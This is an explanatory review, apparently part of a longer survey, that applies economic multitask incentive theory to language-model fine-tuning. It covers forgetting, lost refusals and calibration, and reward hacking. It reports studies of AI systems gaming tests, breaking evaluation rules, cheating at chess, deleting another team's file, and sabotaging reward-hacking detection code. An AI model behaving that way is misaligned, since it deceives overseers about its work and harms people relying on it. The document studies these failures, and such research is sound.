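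The clearest conflict is between mathematics and conversation. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on conversation and then on mathematics, its conversation scores dropped sharply. The reverse order did less damage to mathematics, but the model ended up 9.6 points worse at conversation than one trained on conversation alone. They attribute this smaller gain in conversation to the variety of the model's outputs, which mathematics training tends to reduce and conversation training tends to increase. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients at any one point is symmetric, so the unequal damage has to come from differences in the size of the gradients or from changes during training.

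Rewarding one kind of checkable reasoning often improves other kinds, which is the opposite of what multitask theory predicts for tasks that are substitutes. The theory's prediction fits better when one task has definite answers and the other calls for variety. Programs can't grade many of the qualities that matter in conversation, so developers are more likely to leave those qualities out of the reward.

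### Whether larger models interfere less

In Huang and colleagues' pretraining experiments, interference almost disappeared once models reached 1 billion parameters. Experiments on later training mostly use models larger than that, and they don't show a similar decline. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains scored 0.4 points below separate specialists at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 points below them at 7 billion, though differences this small may be noise.

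*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that interference among mathematics problems became more severe in larger models. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on one task tends to help other tasks more in larger models, while harm is most common in medium-sized models and varies only mildly with size. Lin and colleagues improved on Cai and colleagues' method by 5.7% in a model with 30 billion parameters, which suggests that some interference remained at that size.

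These findings are compatible if tasks interfere for different reasons in small and large models. The smallest pretrained models lacked the capacity for every task. Larger models have the capacity, but the tasks may call for different habits, such as different answer formats or more varied wording. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, fine-tuning on one task tended to harm the other more when both relied on the same internal components. A larger model might learn to switch habits according to the prompt, but training doesn't reinforce this for a task that earns no reward. So if tasks compete through shared updates, increasing model size alone doesn't guarantee less neglect of unrewarded tasks.

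### What the developer chooses to train

The third resource lies outside the model. Every training run needs prompts, computers to generate answers and a way to grade them, and a developer who uses these for mathematics can't use them for another task. The developer, not the model, decides how many examples of each task the model sees.

Cheng and colleagues' dataset shows how grading can determine that decision. Cheng and colleagues began with about 162,000 mathematics problems and 232,000 science questions, and removed duplicates, faulty items and questions of unsuitable difficulty. They kept 54,400 mathematics problems but only 3,600 science questions. A program can check most mathematical answers, but the science answers were often open-ended and needed a small language model as the grader. Because its judgments were noisier, they filtered science more strictly. Mathematics ended up with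 59% of the whole dataset and science with 4%, though no model had chosen mathematics over science.

Computing time also varies by domain. In *To Mix or To Merge*, 400 training steps took 6,404 hours of processor time for programming and 1,141 for science, because the answers differ in length and in the computing time needed to grade them. With the processor time spent on programming, a developer on a fixed budget could instead have run more than five times as many training steps on science.

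To test whether their own allocation of training data caused a model to neglect a task, developers can add that task to the data. If the tasks compete inside the model, performance on the others should get worse. Li and colleagues added programming to a training mixture of mathematics and puzzles. Judging from their averages, the programming score rose from 44.9 to about 74, while mathematics stayed at 49.7 and puzzles at 49.7 or 49.8. The model could do all three, and it had become bad at programming because its training data contained none. The larger mixture had more examples, so the developer probably had to use more computation to get the improvement.

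This result also shows that the two kinds of competition can work together. The developer's omission left programming unprotected, but if the tasks had been independent, the omission alone would have left the programming score at its original 67.5. The score fell to 44.9 because the other training affected programming too, which is a form of drift.

Larger models don't relieve this scarcity and may make it worse. Each answer from a larger model takes more computation to generate, and a better model runs out of useful training questions sooner. Cheng and colleagues discarded any question that a weaker model answered correctly in at least 15 of 16 attempts, because training on it would add little. As models improve, this filter removes more questions, and developers have to find harder ones that they can still grade. If they keep finding them mostly in mathematics and programming, the gap between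 graded and ungraded abilities should widen with each generation of models, even if the ungraded abilities never get worse.

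## What happens to unrewarded behavior during reinforcement fine-tuning

When a bonus for test scores ends, a teacher can go back to the teaching that the bonus didn't reward. The counterpart in a language model is the behavior it learned in earlier training, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests or admitting ignorance. If updates for a rewarded task weaken one of these behaviors, nothing in the model restores it when the rewards stop.

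### Displacement, drift and spillover

Displacement occurs when a model can't earn the full reward while keeping an unrewarded habit. For example, a model that admits ignorance misses points it could have won by guessing. Drift occurs when the model could have earned the same reward with the habit intact, but the updates happen to damage it. Spillover occurs when training on the rewarded task improves the unrewarded behavior. Displacement resembles substitutes in the economic theory, and spillover resembles complements. Drift can look like substitution because one ability rises as another falls, but the loss doesn't help the model earn more reward.

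One way to separate displacement from drift experimentally is to vary the habit's own reward and how far training moves the model. If displacement is the cause, the habit should respond to changes in its own reward, and protecting it should somewhat reduce performance on the rewarded task. If drift is the cause, the damage to the habit should depend on how far the model moves, and protecting the habit should reduce performance very little.

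Comparing models of different sizes also helps identify the cause, because a shortage of parameters should ease as models grow, while a grading rule that penalizes a habit does so at any size. If a lost ability returns quickly when researchers train the model on a little extra data, the model had probably kept most of the underlying skill. But recovery alone doesn't show which mechanism weakened a habit, because rewarding the habit can revive it in either case.

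### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and others by supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the versions on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, programming and instruction following. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial losses on the benchmarks.

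In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss in performance on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives these losses in percentage points, and negative values are improvements.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on the task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
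|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

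Llama also kept its conversational ability after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. It won none after supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles.

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed cost interaction. In the worked example with g = 0.5, unpaid effort is always 3 minus half the paid effort, so the amount of paid work determines the loss on the unpaid task. In the general knowledge experiment, Llama improved more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and lost nothing on other tasks. Most of the losses from supervised fine-tuning were drift, because the model could have learned the task without them.

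As Lambert explains, reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that it takes its examples from the model itself. To test whether this is why it causes less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a method that reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones. This method caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both good and bad answers by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

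Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and found similar results, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. To limit forgetting, the examples therefore need to stay close to what the model currently does.

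*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how training a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions damaged the internal components that supported its earlier skills. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these components than supervised fine-tuning did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

### Distance from the original model

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 20%, and fails in the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can remove the failures and keep the proportions of the two methods, so that the model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B would also make the model solve the problem every time, but with a larger divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

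Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct solution closest to the original model. They also find that distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting on old tasks. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in experiments with a small image classifier and 71% in language models. For the image classifier, the size of the parameter change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

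The image experiment also tested the explanation directly. The classifier had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the classifier least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The classifier then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

The evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting is weaker for language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one comparison, the model with the higher KL divergence forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each correlation rests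 on only six observations.

A possible reason for the mixed results is that small changes on mathematics prompts don't guarantee small changes on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead:

loss on the old task ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and H·D is 0.02, the average reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. Measuring D requires data from the old task, and developers rarely have such data for every ability they want to keep. KL divergence on the new task is easier to measure but guarantees less about performance on the old one.

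The economic theory has no obvious counterpart to this distance. In the theory, a teacher's cost of effort depends on how much of each task she does now, not on what she did last year. An economist could add a cost of changing habits, but this would only make the teacher respond less to a bonus. It wouldn't explain why one way of raising spelling scores would damage her teaching of essay writing when another way of raising them by the same amount would not.

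### When reinforcement learning does forget

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier experiments underestimated forgetting because they often tested abilities that pretraining had covered extensively. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including navigation, geometry and reading financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. A KL penalty on the current task did not prevent this, and it also slowed learning.

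Reinforcement learning on even a single task can weaken a model's unrewarded abilities. In one experiment in *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training on medical images raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on that task from 49.4 to 94.7, but its score on a test of counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5 to 56.6. Its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, rose from 37.4 to 44.8. Across ten unrewarded tests, the average relative gain was about 3%, which doesn't show the drop in counting. Chen and colleagues' figures for losses on other tasks are also averages, so similar drops could be missing from them.

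To prevent such losses, Kumar and colleagues recorded the original model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens, unrelated to any skill, and penalized the model for changing those predictions during training. In another run on the medical task, training without this protection gave a medical score of 99.0 but halved the document-reading score, from 68.6 to 34.4. With the protection, the medical score was 98.5, and no unrewarded score fell by more than 0.3%.

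This is strong evidence of drift, because if the medical reward had required worse document reading, preserving that skill should have lowered the medical score by much more than half a point. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the protection limited the worst loss on any test to between 0.1% and 9.1%. Kumar and colleagues also prove that random sequences can prevent incidental damage, but that protecting abilities close to the rewarded task requires relevant examples.

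These losses did not consistently rise or fall with model size. After standard reinforcement learning on navigation, the worst relative loss was 40.5% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 1.2% for the one with 4 billion, and between 15.0% and 22.6% for the one with 8 billion. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how much of a task the model can already do and how easily it can memorize the rest. Chen and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was far from anything the model already did.

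Other evidence on size is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness fell as fine-tuning changed the models more, but larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, though they tested size only for supervised fine-tuning.

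Most of the severe losses from reinforcement learning in these experiments occurred in models that process images. Kumar and colleagues found far less forgetting in four text-only models, so their largest figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary language models forget.

### Losing answers that used to earn a reward

Drift can damage rewarded abilities too. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) examine models that lose correct solutions while training on a fixed set of problems. For each test problem, they compare the model's final success rate with its best rate at any checkpoint. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model's best rates averaged 28.2 percentage points above its starting rates, but it lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training, leaving a net gain of 10.7.

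Part of the cause is the changing sequence of examples. As the model improves, its answers change, and so do the problems that produce a useful training signal. To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. A Llama model trained on programming lost 12.4 points from earlier peaks with the original order, compared with 4.3 with the shuffled order. Both orders used the same examples, so competition between the behaviors they rewarded can't explain the difference.

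The losses also reduced the variety of successful answers. Shen and colleagues gave models 64 attempts at each problem. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable, but the trained models solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than the original model did. A model can thus get better at problems it often solves while losing solutions it used to find only occasionally.

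Mixing old successful answers into training, known as replay, limited the damage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 68.8% to 75.5%, and average accuracy on a single attempt from 34.4% to 41.3%. If greater accuracy had required fewer kinds of solution, replay should have lowered accuracy, so much of the lost variety here looks like drift. However, replay also reduced the peak gains in six of eight settings.

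During fine-tuning, a language model can lose a solution even though the reward for it hasn't changed. The economic model doesn't predict this, because a worker who earns a bonus for a task has no reason to stop doing it unless the bonus or the costs change.

### Improvements that nobody rewarded

Kumar and colleagues' navigation experiment shows how gains and losses can develop at different rates. They averaged a 2-billion-parameter model's parameters from before and after reinforcement learning, in different proportions. They were testing whether averaging could prevent forgetting, but the results also show the effect of applying more or less of the change that reinforcement learning made to the parameters.

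| Share of the trained model | Navigation (rewarded) | Mathematics with diagrams | General questions about images | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 82.5 |
| 30% | 20.0 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| 60% | 71.5 | 46.7 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 78.7 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 71.3 |

At 30%, the model had made most of the gain in mathematics and slightly more than the full gain on general image questions, though it had learned little navigation. Its counting had barely changed. Most of the decline in counting came later, as the model acquired the rewarded skill.

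The gains on unrewarded tasks are consistent with spillover, but they appeared early, which suggests that they don't come from navigation skill itself. Training may have strengthened a more general habit, such as working through a problem before answering or putting the answer in the expected format. This could also help explain why reinforcement learning in one subject often improved others in the experiments described earlier. A developer who wants these gains may need much less training than it takes to master the rewarded task.

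The method of protection also affects spillover, and random sequences prevented drift without losing the useful side effects. With them, the model scored higher on navigation, at 87.0, and kept a gain of 9.4 points in mathematics with diagrams. Its counting score fell only from 82.5 to 79.6.

### Refusals and confidence

The loss of refusals is better evidence of displacement. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that response never earned a reward. The paper then tested the models on questions that were unanswerable because essential information was missing or contradictory. One 7-billion-parameter model refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training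 and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

A model that could perfectly recognize unanswerable questions would lose no reward by refusing them. But training did not reward the models for distinguishing these questions from answerable ones, and it favored guessing on difficult problems. The habit of answering then carried over to unanswerable questions. Random drift would be less likely than this carryover to move all four models in the same direction.

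Shi and colleagues then replaced part of the training data with unanswerable problems and rewarded refusals on them. When these problems made up 1% of the data, refusals stayed low. At 10%, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, far more than before any reinforcement learning. Its score on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The refusal rate of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed at 10% but reached about 90% at 30%.

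Larger doses of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable ones. When half the data was unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% in one model and from 36% to 25% in another. Some of this loss may have occurred because the models were trained on fewer answerable problems. The trade-off still fits displacement better than drift, since the training that restored refusals also reduced correct answers.

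The refusals extended beyond mathematics. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 9% of the time after ordinary training and 99% with the 10% dose. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. However, their only answerable test questions came from math and science reasoning benchmarks, so the model may also have begun refusing factual questions that it could answer.

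Something similar happens to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities is perfectly calibrated but scores only 52%. Always answering A would score 60%, so rewarding correct answers pushes the model's confidence in A toward 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

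*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) observed this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model more accurate and more confident, but its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration than reinforcement learning but smaller accuracy gains. The original model gave nearly all its sampled answers with high confidence, so reinforcement learning had few cautious answers to strengthen.

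Displacement explains overconfidence well, because the reward favors certainty over dividing probability honestly. This doesn't mean accuracy and calibration must conflict. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that training directly for calibration often reduces accuracy, but finds that a reward based on confidence in both the reasoning and the answer avoids much of that loss.

### Safety after reasoning training

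Some of the largest reported losses concern safety. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a version that others had trained to reason at length. Average accuracy on three reasoning tests rose from 40.8% to 63.4%, but the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers also rose, from 16.7% to 60.4%. The reasoning training was supervised, so these results aren't evidence of what reinforcement learning does to refusals.

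Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusals, also by supervised training. When the examples contained only a short, fixed passage of reasoning, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but reasoning accuracy fell by 30.9 points. When the examples contained long reasoning, accuracy fell by only 7.1 points, but harmful answers remained at 30.8%.

The quick return of refusals suggests that the model had kept much of its ability to recognize harmful requests. The loss of reasoning looks more like displacement, because the short examples taught the model to stop thinking early. This explanation is uncertain, since training on longer examples also left the model much less safe than training on short ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which shorter reasoning produced a better balance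 between safety and reasoning.

*SAVeR²* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning with safety rewards that a program can check, after brief supervised training. The method is meant to improve safety without reducing general ability. If it works across many models, the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues measured comes largely from how they restored refusals, and improving safety need not weaken reasoning.

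## Whether reward hacking is misdirected work or manipulation of the score

The losses described so far came from distortion, in which the reward measures what it is supposed to measure but favors the wrong mix of qualities, as in Baker's geometry of value and measure. A model can also manipulate the measure by raising its score without doing the work that the score should track. Both count as reward hacking. A developer can correct distortion by changing what the measure rewards, but correcting manipulation requires a measure that is harder to game.

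### Manipulation in the economic theory

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. They also point out that manipulation, if it wastes resources, can replace measurement error as a reason for weak incentives.

A small example shows how. Suppose honest effort t costs the agent ½t², and raising the measure by m without working costs ½k·m². If pay is a for each unit of the measure, the agent chooses t = a and m = a/k. With honest effort worth B1 a unit, the principal's benefit minus the agent's costs is

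B1·a − ½a² − a²/(2k)

This is highest at a = B1/(1 + 1/k). With a noisy measure that cannot be manipulated, the best rate would be B1/(1 + r·σ²), so manipulation lowers the best rate as much as noise does when 1/k = r·σ². If manipulation is as costly as honest work (k = 1), the best rate is half of B1. If it is a quarter as costly, the best rate is a fifth of B1.

The loss in this example is the effort that the agent wastes on manipulation. A language model that manipulates a score wastes at most some computation, so this reason for weak incentives mostly disappears. But training creates a different loss, because a model that earns its reward by cheating gets no practice at the task, and the update makes it more likely to cheat again. The agent in the example works just as hard whether or not it also manipulates the measure.

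Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can lead people to put effort into improvement instead of gaming. Suppose a student has a fixed number of hours. An hour of studying adds 2 points to her test score and 2 to her homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one of them. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating raises her grade more. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating earns 3, so she studies, even though cheating would raise either score faster.

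If an hour of cheating added 5 points, no weighting of the two scores would make her study. She could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 on the homework, then use the remaining 12 minutes to raise her scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whether the teacher can induce studying depends on how much cheating time it takes to match an hour of studying, regardless of how many hours the student has. If any rule that rewards higher scores can induce studying, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

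They also note that an agent with a constant cost per unit of effort behaves exactly like an agent with some fixed budget of effort and no cost. A language model faces a similar limit within a single answer, because it can't give both a program that solves the problem and a different one that only appears to solve it.

### Which AI behavior is which

| Behavior | State of the measure | Has the model done the graded work? | Kind |
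|---|---|---|---|
| Padding an answer | Intact, but rewards length too much | Yes | Distortion |
| Flattering a user | Intact, but rewards approval | Depends on what the ratings should track | Either |
| Writing a program that works only on the tests | Intact, but covers few cases | No | Manipulation |
| Altering the grader | Changed | No | Manipulation |

Flattery is hard to classify because developers use ratings for two purposes. If they want to know whether users are satisfied, a flattering answer provides what they measure, and the mistake is giving satisfaction too much weight. Wang and Huang treat flattery this way. If developers want the ratings to show whether answers are accurate, flattery is manipulation because it raises the score without improving accuracy. Raters who check the facts would prevent this manipulation but would not necessarily correct the excess weight on satisfaction.

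A program written to fit its tests falls in a gray area. It may look like distortion because it leaves the grader untouched, but if it handles only the tested cases, passing gives a false impression that it works in general. Schools have the same gray area. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote a list by Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, in which "reallocation", "alignment" and "coaching" come between working harder and cheating. A teacher who spends more time on tested subjects is reallocating effort, and one who drills the exact questions is close to cheating.

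Some cases involve only an attempt. In one test of AI agents, models often wrongly assumed they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. The testers counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, though they doubted whether it was really cheating when there were no answers to find.

### How often models cheat

That case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests how well AI models work on their own. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%, and it cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR offers possible reasons for the difference: the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may have been harder, and the software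 connecting the model to its tools was different.

Human experts attempted the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores. METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Incentive theory would predict more cheating from the people, who had money at stake, than from o3, which received no reward for its score in the test. METR concludes that o3 had learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

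These rates are hard to interpret because a model might cheat without anyone noticing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and stronger models generally cheated more. Because honest success is impossible on these tasks, the results don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

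The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which have rules about which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break these rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates based on 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and another model tried to cheat on it so persistently that it set off a security alert.

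Newer models differ far more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other models' rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but not enough to explain a gap of 60 points.

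Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both distortion and manipulation. Besides tampering with the scorer, it covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so the measure was accurate but left out the other team's needs. A low overall rate of cheating is good news about both problems, but a developer can't tell from a high rate which one to fix.

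### Whether models cheat to save effort

A worker may cheat because it is easier than doing the job. If models cheat for the same reason, something in their training or use must act like an effort cost. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than doing the real task. They cut a model's written reasoning short at different points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. A model that uses a loophole scores highly after only a small part of its reasoning, while one that solves the problem honestly needs most of it. This method detected hidden cheating much better than a second model that read the reasoning.

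The method shows that cheating takes less reasoning, but not that models cheat for that reason. Training on outcomes can favor cheating even if it doesn't penalize computation. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time while its honest ones succeed 30% of the time. Cheating then makes up about 14% of the rewarded answers, so training strengthens it. If honest attempts also succeed 90% of the time, cheating makes up only 5% of the rewarded answers, however much reasoning it saves. Saving reasoning would matter only if training penalized length or cut off long answers.

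Several results fit this explanation better than a wish to avoid work. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program far too strong for them (Ward 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). o3 never won honestly but cheated in 88% of its runs. *ImpossibleBench* also leaves no honest way to pass, because its tests contradict the instructions. GPT-5 cheated much less on it when it could stop and report the conflict. Even without that option, a model that cheated to save effort could have given up instead.

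But models don't always cheat when a task is impossible. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in only 36% of its chess games, though it faced the same opponent. And none of these experiments tests whether a model cheats on a task it can reliably solve. To find out, researchers could keep the honest success rate constant and vary only how much reasoning an honest solution takes. If models cheated more when honest solutions took more reasoning, their cheating would respond to effort as the economic theory assumes.

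### Instructions, warnings and examples

Economists expect a penalty for cheating to reduce it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. When the prompt listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the warning increased cheating in four models. The models that still cheated shifted from searching for published solutions toward probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles substitution between tasks, though here the models substituted one form of cheating for another.

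Simply asking models to use intended methods has had less effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that, on one research task, o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. Each prompt had 20 runs, so the difference is three runs and could be chance. o3 understood the request, at least in one case that METR examined. When asked ten times whether a plan to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, clarifying the instructions again made no difference, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced cheating from ten runs in ten to three in ten.

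Examples can matter more than rewards or warnings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. That fits incentive theory, because the example shows that cheating is rewarded. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, whereas a worker who cares only about pay would learn from the rejection that the trick doesn't work. When agents moved to a new problem with no submissions to see, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

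### When learned cheating spreads

In incentive theory, a bonus changes what an agent does but not what it wants. A teacher who alters her pupils' test answers to earn a bonus doesn't become more likely to sabotage the school. A language model rewarded for cheating can become more likely to commit sabotage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) showed this. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that they knew the model could exploit.

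As the model learned to cheat, its other misconduct also increased. It became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Training had not rewarded any of this misconduct. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in them, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. According to Faisal, Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat went on to show more serious misconduct.

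The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and that permission to cheat weakened the association. The rewards were the same with both prompts, and so was most of the rewarded behavior. A theory in which behavior depends only on payoffs and costs could explain why the model learned to cheat, but not why the other misconduct fell.

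Cheating can increase even when training never rewards it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked a model to cheat on programming problems and kept only the honest answers. They then trained the model on these answers without the request to cheat. The trained model cheated more often than the original. The researchers suspect that the reasoning in these answers, which often discussed the tests, taught the model to focus on passing them.

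This result is also a problem for the selection arithmetic used above. That arithmetic counts answers, so it predicts that cheating will disappear if training keeps only honest ones. But training also reinforces the reasoning in those answers. To predict what a model will learn, a developer needs to know how the model reached its answers as well as which ones earned a reward.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

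Wang and Huang expect manipulation to become more common as AI improves. They distinguish a Goodhart regime, in which an agent shifts its resources toward whatever a fixed evaluation covers, from a Campbell regime, in which it also makes the evaluation less effective. The agent weakens the evaluation by producing work that is harder to judge, not by altering the evaluator's code.

The paper's first conjecture is that an agent switches to the second regime, manipulating the score, once its budget B passes some threshold. Returns to honest work start high enough that manipulation isn't worthwhile, but they fall as the budget grows, and past the threshold manipulation yields more. The second conjecture is that the principal may then be worse off with a more capable agent, which the paper calls a capability trap.

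Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved either conjecture. They assume that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents improve, because more capable agents produce more complex work. This is plausible, but a more capable agent might also explain its work more clearly, and developers can use better models as evaluators. Wang and Huang also haven't shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with the budget. If it doesn't, there could be several thresholds, with the agent returning to honest work between them.

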